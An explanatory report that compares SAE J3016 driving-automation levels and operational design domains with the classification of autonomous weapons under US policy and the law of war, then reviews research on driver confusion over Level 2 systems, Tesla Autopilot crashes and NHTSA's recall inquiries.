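# Driving-Automation Levels and Operational Design Domains as Models for Weapon Autonomy

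## What are driving-automation levels, operational design domains and autonomous weapons?

Driving-automation levels are six numbered categories, from 0 to 5, that describe how a person and a machine divide the work of driving. An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day, for which engineers designed an automated system. Both terms come from the car industry. An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself once somebody has activated it. Makers of driverless taxis and autonomous weapons both have to decide in advance the circumstances in which the machine may act with nobody watching. Carmakers have a written vocabulary for this, which appeals to people who think about weapons because it might help to limit a weapon in the same way, by time, area and type of target.

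Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts, first issued J3016 in 2014 and wrote the current edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). J3016 is voluntary. Its levels describe features and set no requirements, so failing to meet the definition of Level 4 does not make a feature unsafe or unlawful.

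SAE International still lists the revision of 30 April 2021 as the latest. The ISO counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is also still the current published edition. Work on a successor began in August 2023, and ISO/SAE plan to publish it as a technical specification.

### The terms underneath the levels

The driving task, in full the "dynamic driving task", is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go and when to set off, even in a car that does all its own driving. The most important element for the levels is watching and responding, which SAE International groups together as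 "object and event detection and response". Much of the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is whether the driver or the system does this.

Fallback is the response when driving cannot continue as before, either because something has failed or because conditions no longer match the operational design domain (a domain exit). A person performs the fallback by taking over the driving or by bringing the car safely to a halt. An automated system performs it by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the problem, the car might stop in its lane, or pull on to the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for help.

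Driving and fallback are separate abilities, and a system can have one without the other. SAE International gives the example of a feature that can park itself on a hard shoulder only where there is a clear one. Such a feature may drive very well but still needs a person in reserve.

The operational design domain ("domain" for short) is the set of conditions in which a feature is specifically designed to work. It can include limits on place, weather and time of day, and it can require that certain kinds of road or traffic be present or absent. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles an hour. Another is a lorry that collects parts from a sea port by day and carries them along a set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Each feature has exactly one domain, which may combine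 many variables, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are within their limits. The lorry is therefore outside its domain if it drives the set route at night or leaves that route by day.

### Levels 0 to 5

SAE International classifies a feature by whether the system steers or controls speed, whether it does both at once, whether it also monitors the driving environment and responds to it, whether it also performs the fallback, and whether its operational design domain is limited. The answers determine the feature's level, as shown below.

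| Level | Name | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches and responds | Who handles failure | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one part each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
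| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 0 the driver does everything. Many modern safety devices are Level 0. Automatic emergency braking, for example, acts only for a moment, so it does not take over any part of the driving task on a sustained basis. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without responding to the traffic ahead.

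Adaptive cruise control is a Level 1 feature because it responds to the car in front by adjusting speed to keep a gap. A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering, but not both at the same time. The driver does the rest, watches the road throughout, and must take over the whole task immediately when needed.

A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time. The driver may have little to do with hands and feet but still watches the road, corrects the system's mistakes and deals with any failure. Under J3016, this person is still the driver. A current example is Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, a "point-to-point" driver-assistance system. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that the company is bringing it to the United States, starting with an early-access programme in some Californian cities in December 2026. Such a system can cover most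 of a journey and remain at Level 2 because the driver must supervise it throughout.

At Level 3, the system watches the road instead of the driver. An early example is Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in 2021 for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. SAE International describes this type of system as a traffic-jam feature for motorways, which the driver switches on in dense traffic. The system then performs the entire driving task, and the person in the driver's seat becomes what J3016 terms a "fallback-ready user". This person need not watch the road or the system, but has to be receptive, meaning able to notice an alert and act on it. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can respond to without having been listening for it.

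When the jam clears, the feature is about to leave its domain, and the system issues a takeover request, called a "request to intervene" in J3016. It keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person prepares to resume. J3016 assigns people this role, but experiments have to show how well they perform it. If nobody responds, a separate function in some cars brings the vehicle to a controlled stop, possibly in its lane. SAE International calls that a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as a fallback by the driving system.

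A Level 4 system also performs the fallback. No one aboard has to be ready to take over, so everyone is a passenger and may sleep. The system may prompt a passenger to drive once the motorway ends, but if the passenger ignores the prompt, the car will still reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The system may also delay handing over control when a passenger requests it.

Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation*, treats Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, as the standard example of Level 4. Waymo's service reached 14 cities at the start of September 2026, when it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). On 14 October, the company opened the service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

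Within a city, Waymo may also limit its service by type of road. When it opened Dallas to the general public on 4 August, it did not yet offer rides on the city's freeways. An earlier entry in Waymo's *From the road* (2026) explains that driverless testing there, the last step before carrying the public, had yet to begin.

A service area can also be much smaller than the law allows. In August 2026, California's regulators gave Waymo the last approvals it needed to serve the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento, and southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, adds that the company will expand into this territory gradually. A map of where passengers can ride is therefore only a rough guide to what the cars can do. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may set a domain's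 limits based on revenue or risk as well as technical ability.

Level 5 has the same division of labour as Level 4. The system drives, watches the road and handles failures, and nobody aboard has any duty. The only difference is the domain, which is limited at Level 4 and unlimited at Level 5. If Waymo extended its cars' domain to every road and all ordinary weather, they would move from Level 4 to Level 5, and nobody's role would change. "Unlimited" means that the system must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive within its region of the world, so it may still pull over and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road.

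### A level belongs to a feature

A driving-automation level applies to a feature, and only while that feature is engaged, so it is nearly always wrong to speak of "a Level 3 car". One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 1 lane centring and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. On a commute, its owner might drive to the motorway at Level 0, use the cruise control at Level 1, sit in a jam at Level 3 and return to Level 0 at the exit. The exception is a vehicle designed to run without a driver on every trip, where the feature and the vehicle have the same level.

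The level also reflects what the manufacturer intended. SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it from knowledge of the design. The level describes the role the user is meant to perform, so misuse doesn't change it. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel with a Level 3 feature engaged is still officially the fallback-ready user. Similarly, a prototype robotaxi designed for Level 4 is still Level 4 when a test driver is aboard.

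A higher level does not mean a better or smarter machine, because the level describes the human's role and not the conditions, such as rain, that the machine can handle. Driverless shuttles have run between airport terminals for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers, and they are Level 4. A Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to engineer. The shuttle has the higher level because its domain is so simple. SAE International therefore asks for both the level and the domain of any feature between Levels 1 and 4, and calls the pair a "usage specification".

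### How engineers write a domain down

J3016 gives examples of operational design domains but no full list of the attributes to specify. Engineers take that list from the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) and an earlier British specification, BSI PAS 1883 (2020). Both sort the attributes into three groups: scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Scenery covers fixed features, such as the geographic zone, the type of road, junctions, lane markings and tunnels. Environment covers weather, light, smoke or dust in the air, and the quality of communications. Dynamic elements include moving objects, such as other traffic and pedestrians, and the vehicle's own speed.

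To write a domain, engineers go through the attributes and state which values they accept. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, works through a small case: a system that may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Each condition becomes a statement with an attribute, a relation and a value:

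- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

Each statement is either true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside its domain when all of them are true. Precision matters even in a translation this short, because a car travelling at exactly 60 km/h satisfies the English sentence but not the formula.

Shakeri treats the operational design domain as part of a larger operational domain, which contains every combination of values that the attributes could take. Suppose there are three types of road (motorway, regional and rural) and a pedestrian is either present or absent. That gives six combinations, each possible at any speed. The system's designers accept only one of the six, and only below 60 km/h. All the other conditions can still occur on a road, but the designers did not build the system for them.

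The example contains statements about scenery and moving objects but none about the environment, so, read literally, it lets the car drive in thick fog at night. Shakeri kept the example simple on purpose, but longer specifications in this form also leave any attribute they don't mention unrestricted. A checklist such as ISO 34503 helps by prompting engineers to consider conditions like fog before a car encounters them.

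Shakeri objects that ISO and BSI describe their lists as taxonomies of the operational design domain. The lists catalogue the road environment in general, whereas an operational design domain belongs to one system and changes whenever its engineers change the sensors or the design. The objection helps prevent confusion between the conditions for which engineers designed a machine and the conditions it actually meets.

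If a pedestrian climbs over the barrier onto the motorway, the car is outside its designed domain, even though the domain itself has not changed. To detect this, the system has to monitor its surroundings and compare them with the statements that define the domain, and the comparison is only as good as the sensors. If the cameras miss the pedestrian, every statement still appears true, and the system cannot detect that the car is outside its domain.

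Driving-automation systems need some tolerance for brief departures from their operational design domains. SAE International describes a Level 3 feature whose domain requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines disappear for a short stretch, the system continues by using its digital map and following the vehicle in front, but it issues a takeover request when they later disappear for longer. The system determines when a change in conditions calls for fallback, so in practice the edge of a domain depends on the engineers' judgement built into the software, as well as on the written list of conditions.

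### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous". Some people use it only for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US state laws apply it to roughly Level 3 and above. The word also suggests self-government, but even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands. People still use the word for weapons, and the US military gives it a fairly exact meaning.

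*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ..." Selecting a target means identifying the individual object or specific group that the weapon will attack, and an engagement is one attack on that object or group. The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, learning or sophistication, so a fairly simple machine can meet it. The directive does not apply to land or sea mines.

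The Department of Defense distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to impact, provided the operator decides which of them to attack. A "specific group" has to be a particular set of targets, such as one flight of aircraft or one formation of tanks, and not a general type, such as a model of tank.

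A loitering munition is a flying weapon that searches an area for a target and destroys itself in attacking it. It is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out one vehicle on the video feed for it to attack. It is autonomous if the operator launches it to attack whatever fits its target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data, such as shape, heat or radar emission, that it treats as a target. The airframe, warhead and software could be identical in both cases, and some weapons have both modes.

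The department counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even when an operator can watch it and halt an attack. It calls the subtype with this kind of oversight "operator-supervised". "Supervise" therefore means different things in the two fields, since the person supervising a Level 2 car is driving it, but an operator supervising one of these weapons may have no part in choosing its targets.

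The definition sets no limit on time or place, but elsewhere the directive requires engagements to stay within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. One stated aim of the directive is to reduce "unintended engagements". This report uses the plainer term "false engagement" for an attack on a person or object that the weapon's users did not intend to attack.

The department reminds people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons that they must also comply with the law of war. Three of its rules, set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), apply to every attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if attackers should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.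 Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimise civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

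## What happens when the six levels are applied to weapons?

The most literal attempt to apply the driving levels to weapons is a six-line list, posted on a personal blog, that rewords every level of J3016 for a weapon's operator. Chip Overclock (2022), who had never worked on such weapons, offered the list as a passing idea in *Human-Machine Teaming and Autonomous Lethal Weapons Systems*.

| Level | J3016, for a car | Chip Overclock's version, for a weapon |
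|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver does everything | Operator has full control at all times |
| 1 | System steers or controls speed | Automation may help with targeting, stabilisation and so on |
| 2 | System steers and controls speed while the driver watches | Operator may hand over control but can override the automation |
| 3 | System drives, and a person takes over on request | Automation may take control if it detects that the operator is impaired |
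| 4 | System drives and handles failures in a limited domain | Automation operates the weapon, but a person must approve a decision to kill |
| 5 | As Level 4, in an unlimited domain | Automation decides to kill with no human guidance or approval |

At Level 3 in this version, the machine takes over from the person, which is the reverse of J3016. The order of the levels is also odd, because Level 4 gives the machine less freedom than Level 2. The weapon can act at Level 2 unless the operator overrides it, but at Level 4 it has to wait for approval.

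The list also leaves out the operational design domain, so Level 5, the top of the scale, includes any weapon that kills without approval, however simple. A reader commented under the post that landmines already do this, and Chip Overclock agreed.

*Killer Robots Beyond the Loop* (Bailey, 2025), a master's paper by a Canadian officer at the Canadian Forces College, uses self-driving cars to introduce military drones. It explains the six levels for cars but applies only one distinction to drones, between automated and autonomous. Bailey calls a drone automated if it follows a pre-programmed strike plan, and autonomous if it selects targets or changes its mission in response to events, especially if a human cannot practically override it.

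Bailey places the same line between Levels 2 and 3 in cars, arguing that a Level 2 car cannot change its route to avoid congestion and a Level 3 car must. But J3016 excludes route choice from the driving task at every level. At Level 3, the system takes over watching the road from the driver. The mistake matters for weapons because choosing a target resembles choosing a destination, and the driving levels do not measure who chooses the destination.

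The civil drone industry has borrowed the scale more faithfully. *The 5 Levels of Drone Autonomy*, by the consultancy Drone Industry Insights, gives one version, which also appears in DroneLife (2019). At Level 0 the pilot controls every movement by hand, as with racing drones. At Level 1 the drone can take over a function such as holding altitude, but it cannot control speed and direction at the same time, the same limit that applies at Level 1 in cars. At Level 2, "partial automation", the pilot is still responsible for safe operation. These levels grade only flying, so an armed drone could fly itself very well while a person still chose every target.

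Ukrainian drone makers use numbers differently. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *The Fourth Law*, sets out the roadmap of The Fourth Law, a company that makes guidance modules for drones:

1. Guidance over the last stretch to a target
2. Guidance for dropping bombs
3. Autonomous search and destroy
4. Full navigation without GPS
5. Autonomous take-off and landing

The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, describes last-stretch guidance as the first of five steps towards drones that need no pilot, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*. The steps are engineering functions, and their order does not correspond to how much responsibility a person keeps. With the company's current guidance and bombing modules, a person picks the target. The search-and-destroy step would give that choice to the drone, the most important change under the law of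 war. A drone could take off by itself and navigate without GPS while an operator still chose its targets.

Armed forces tried their own levels long before this. Andrew Williams reviews several in a chapter of Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume. One ten-step scale, by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the human. Its middle levels include a computer that acts only with approval and one that gives the human limited time to veto. The US Navy's research office used six levels. The highest, "fully autonomous", required no human intervention across all *planned* conditions, so it still assumed a limited domain.

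In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed many such studies and concluded that they were not useful to designers. As Williams recounts, the task force objected that levels drew attention to the computer rather than to how computer and operator work together. It also found that one system could be at several levels at the same stage of a mission. It recommended dropping levels and instead stating which functions belong to the human and which to the machine, a division that could change between phases of a mission.

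### Five weapons on the driving scale

Placing a weapon on J3016's scale requires a counterpart for each part of the driving task. Guiding the weapon can stand in for steering and controlling speed, and finding and selecting a target can stand in for watching the road and responding. Fallback is whatever happens when the weapon fails or leaves its domain. Target selection has to count as part of the task, even though choosing a destination is not part of the driving task for a car. Otherwise the scale would not distinguish between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons as the Department of Defense defines them.

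A laser-guided bomb moves its fins to steer towards laser light reflected from the target. A person in an aircraft or on the ground selects the target, keeps the laser on it and can swing the beam away if a civilian appears. The bomb is Level 1 because it has no engine and controls only its direction. Adding a motor and a throttle would make it Level 2 without changing anyone's role. The distinction between Levels 1 and 2 therefore means very little to someone aiming a bomb, although it matters to a driver, who has to control both steering and speed.

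The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes control for roughly the last 500 metres of a drone's flight, after the operator has selected a target on the video feed. The company's own drone, at its top speed of 80 km/h, covers that distance in a little over 20 seconds. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use this drone and calls it autonomous. Under the Department of Defense's definition, it is semi-autonomous because a person selects the target.

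If the operator can watch the final approach and break off the attack, the drone resembles a Level 2 car. But its makers designed the module to keep working when jamming cuts the radio link, and the operator can then neither see nor steer. Level 3 does not fit either, since nobody is waiting to take over. If the target were only a destination, the drone would be at Level 4 for the last 500 metres, like a taxi completing a trip that a passenger had ordered. Once target selection counts as part of the task, Level 2 is the nearest match, though a poor one.

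A naval mine lies on the seabed or floats on a cable, and explodes when a ship touches it or when its sensors detect a magnetic field or sound that matches its settings. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, but a mine with sensors performs the whole task of detecting and attacking a target without help. Whether that makes it Level 4 depends on the fallback. A mine that disarms itself after a set time has something like a minimal risk condition, but one that stays live indefinitely has no fallback. J3016 has no level for a machine that performs the whole task when neither the machine nor a person handles failures.

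The Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) explains that the gun's computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its path leads to the ship and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects heading for the ship at speeds within a preset range, which the crew can adjust. A commander decides when to switch it on, and an operator supervises and can abort an attack.

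The Phalanx fits Level 4 better than Level 2, even though an operator supervises it. A Level 2 driver completes the driving task by noticing what the system misses, whereas the Phalanx completes its task alone, and faster than a person could. Its operator has a veto, like a passenger who can ask a driverless taxi to stop. But if the navy relies on the operator to catch mistakes, such as the gun taking an airliner for a threat, then the operator is doing part of the watching and the same gun belongs at Level 2.

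**Harpy.** This Israeli loitering munition attacks radars and is the clearest Level 4 system of the five. It flies to an area its users set in advance, switches on a radar-detecting seeker, and dives on a source that fits its target profile. No human takes part after launch. Boulanin and Verbruggen add that most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no suitable target, which can serve as a fallback.

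Its successor, Harop, has an autonomous mode and a mode in which an operator supervises and can abort until a few seconds before impact. J3016 assigns levels to features rather than vehicles, which works well for Harop because its two modes would have different levels. Azerbaijan reportedly used the supervised mode in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, when it hit six Armenian military targets.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target | Human role afterwards | Nearest level | Where, when and what it attacks |
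|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | A person | Keeps the laser on the target | 1 | One chosen target, during the bomb's fall |
| Lock-on drone | A person | Watches, if the link holds | 2 | One chosen target, over the last 500 metres |
| Naval mine | The mine | None | 4, if it can disarm itself | Ships that pass one spot, perhaps for years |
| Phalanx | The gun | Watches and can abort | 4, or 2 if the navy relies on the operator | Fast objects heading for one ship, while the gun is on |
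| Harpy | The munition | None | 4 | Radars in a preset area, for hours |

### What Level 4 leaves out

The argument that mines, the Phalanx and Harpy are all Level 4 therefore holds, with two qualifications about the mine's fallback and the Phalanx's operator. The three have little else in common. A mine stays in one place and may outlast the war. The Phalanx defends a ship, with the ship's crew nearby, mostly against uncrewed objects. Harpy crosses into enemy territory and searches for targets whose exact positions its users may not know. The limits on time, place and target are a much better guide to the danger to civilians than the level the three weapons share.

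The same type of gun can need different limits in different places. Boulanin and Verbruggen compare the Phalanx at sea with its land-based counterpart, Centurion C-RAM. The ship's gun can fire at surface craft, such as fast attack boats, and at threats from the air. The land version engages only incoming projectiles in the air, apparently because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land. Both can perform the whole task, and the important safety decision is to restrict the land version's domain, which doesn't change its level.

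Car engineers have the same problem. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (Betz, Lutwitzi and Peters, 2024) points out that one Level 4 vehicle might be able to drive at night and another might not. It proposes a short code that gives the level followed by the country, other road users, type of road, weather and light, speed, and any extra requirements. It also cites a proposal to split Level 4 into five parts according to the road, from dedicated guideways to disorganised areas. Both remedies add information about the domain, which J3016 already calls for alongside the level.

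Weapons may need the extra information more than cars do, because more of them are reaching Level 4. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets. With suitable fallbacks, those missiles would be at Level 4, the same level as a sea mine.

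### Where attacking differs from driving

Because driving is continuous and an attack is brief, a strict reader could put a gun that fires for a few seconds at Level 0, alongside automatic emergency braking. The natural reply is that the weapon monitors its surroundings continuously. The Phalanx scans the sky for as long as it is switched on, and a mine's sensors stay active for months.

That makes the classification work, but the idea of supervision that goes with it still doesn't fit weapons. A Level 2 driver can correct a drifting car many times a minute, and each correction restores safety, whereas a person supervising a weapon may have only one chance to stop it and none to undo the attack. None of the five weapons fits Level 3, which would mean selecting and attacking targets without a person but prompting one to take over when the weapon neared its limits.

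J3016 also assumes one driver, who has the duty to watch and the controls to act. In an attack, several people share that role. A commander decides where and when to use the weapon, an operator programs and launches it, and both may be unable to stop it when it strikes. Calling the operator "the driver" would hide the part played by the commander, who may have made all the decisions that determine whom the weapon can hit.

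Software complicates the question further. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, distinguish between deciding to start an operation, choosing targets, and using a particular weapon. Some militaries already use AI to recommend targets, but Horowitz and Kahn do not count that software as a weapon system because humans decide whether to act on its advice.

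The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, disagrees. Its *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should also cover software that selects targets and directs force, because a definition limited to the munition leaves out the layer where the lethal decision is made. Suppose that software recommends a truck as a target, an officer approves it after a glance, and a drone locks on. Whichever definition is right, a level assigned to the drone would be the same if the officer had spent an hour studying the truck.

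Level 5 is the hardest level to apply to weapons. Ukrainian drone makers often talk about "full autonomy", by which Azhnyuk means drones that can run their own missions without a pilot. Such drones are Level 4 if their missions have limits. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance-module maker Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his company was not pursuing full autonomy, and pointed to the ten years Tesla had spent on self-driving.

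A Level 5 weapon would work wherever and whenever a competent soldier could fight, against any target that soldier could lawfully attack. No commander could lawfully launch it on those terms, because nobody can judge whether an attack is proportionate without knowing some limits on its place, time and target.

An unlimited domain describes what a weapon *can* do, and a commander could still confine it to one valley for one hour, so the design itself would not necessarily be unlawful. But the commander would then be relying on limits set for the mission, which the level does not describe. While a robotaxi company has good reason to extend its domain because each new district brings customers, a commander has a legal reason to narrow a weapon's bounds for every attack, however capable the weapon is.

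### The case for keeping levels

The best reason to keep the levels is that they define who is responsible for what. Betz and colleagues criticise J3016 as a measure of technology, but keep it in their own scheme as a "level of responsibility" and consider it essential for the legal framework. Bailey uses the levels in the same way, to show where liability begins to move away from the driver.

A military version could be useful for similar reasons. Operators would know from a Level 2 label that they must watch the whole attack and be ready to stop it, and their superiors would know not to give them six weapons to watch at once. A commander would know from a Level 4 label that nobody will catch a mistake after launch, so all the precautions must come beforehand. The labels would also make it harder to describe a weapon as supervised when jamming routinely cuts off its supervisor. They would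 only work if people understood them, and misleading product names have made that difficult even with cars.

A low level would not make a weapon safe, though. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Boulanin and Verbruggen recount that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly reported an aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, who had the responsibility that a low level would have assigned them, were under stress and expecting an attack. They mistook the aircraft for a descending warplane and decided to fire.

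Some kind of gradation would also be useful in practice. Horowitz and Kahn complain that people use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill and when. They attribute part of this year's public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic to the difference between the company's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". A yes-or-no definition also obscures how old the technology is. During the Vietnam War, American bombs steered themselves onto bridges that humans had identified as targets, and the Phalanx has been in service since the 1980s.

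Horowitz and Kahn propose asking "How autonomous is it?" They describe a spectrum that depends on both the technology and the choices people make when they use it. They define autonomy as the degree of discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. On that definition, a Harpy that searches for 20 minutes around an isolated air-defence site is less autonomous than an identical one that searches for hours across a region where airports also run radars, although J3016 would put both at Level 4.

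## What does the confusion over Level 2 teach about labels?

A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the person behind the wheel is still driving. Drivers find this hard to believe because the car may need no correction for many minutes on a clear motorway, and looking away usually does no harm. But the system occasionally misses something, and the driver must already be watching when it does. The operator of a supervised weapon would be in much the same position. Carmakers have sold Level 2 systems for more than a decade, long enough to show how people understand them.

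### What drivers think the names mean

Buyers mostly learn about these systems through brand names. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, asked more than 2,000 American drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems without revealing who made them. Each driver answered questions about two names chosen at random, so each name received roughly 800 answers. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. Six per cent thought they could safely nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

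The respondents had the two systems backwards. As Digital Trends pointed out, Autopilot required hands on the wheel, while Cadillac's Super Cruise let drivers take them off in the right conditions. Tesla objected that the survey did not represent the views of owners of its cars. The objection is fair, since people who have used a system know more about it than its name.

IIHS later surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used one of three systems. Even with this experience, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

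Super Cruise had the worst result in the survey even though its name had misled fewer people in 2019. Its television advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the car let them do this. The owners of the three systems also differed in age and sex, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of marketing. But it suggests that people judge a system by how it behaves as well as by its name.

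The design of the steering may matter too. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners, some of whose cars let them adjust the steering without switching the system off. These owners were 40% to 48% less likely than the others to say they would drive hands-free in conditions that most people would find worrying.

To see what drivers do, rather than what they say in surveys, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a Tesla to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports that they drove about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalated warnings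 fell by 64%.

The sensor measured force on the steering wheel, and the drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time. They also looked away from the road more often around the alerts. The sample was only 14 people, and one of them accounted for 12 of the 16 times the system locked a driver out. A companion study of 29 people in a Volvo found more distraction with the system on than off, whichever version of the software they had.

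### Three fatal crashes

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the car went under the trailer. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting him stop paying attention for long periods on a road with cross traffic, which Tesla had not designed the system to handle.

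In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for.

The next crash in the series was at Mountain View, California, in March 2018. A Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane and hit a barrier where an exit split from the motorway. The board concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him. A year later, at Delray Beach in Florida, a Model 3 on Autopilot went under a lorry crossing the highway, in a crash similar to the one at Williston. This time the board listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to its intended conditions among the causes.

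Tesla told the board that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where the system is suitable. J3016 contradicts the claim that the limits did not apply, since it gives every Level 2 feature a limited domain. But J3016 does not require a car to enforce that domain, so Tesla could treat the domain as advice to the driver.

An enforced domain would have kept Autopilot off at Williston and Delray Beach, where traffic could cross the highway. It would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, which happened on a motorway, the right kind of road for Autopilot. Only a better system or an attentive driver would have helped there.

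### The recall, the verdict and the name

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was slower to find fault. It closed its first Autopilot investigation without identifying a trend of safety defects, but cautioned that this did not rule them out. AgriNews (2023) reports that it did criticise Tesla's marketing.

A second investigation reached a harsher conclusion. For NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

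- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a road with poor grip, such as a wet one.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

Foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It attributed the gap to weak checks on the driver combined with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving.

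Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with stronger warnings. Four months later the regulator, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found that the update had not changed when the warnings began, according to *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024). Tesla had updated almost 99% of the recalled cars by January 2026, according to *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (NHTSA, 2026), but that figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention.

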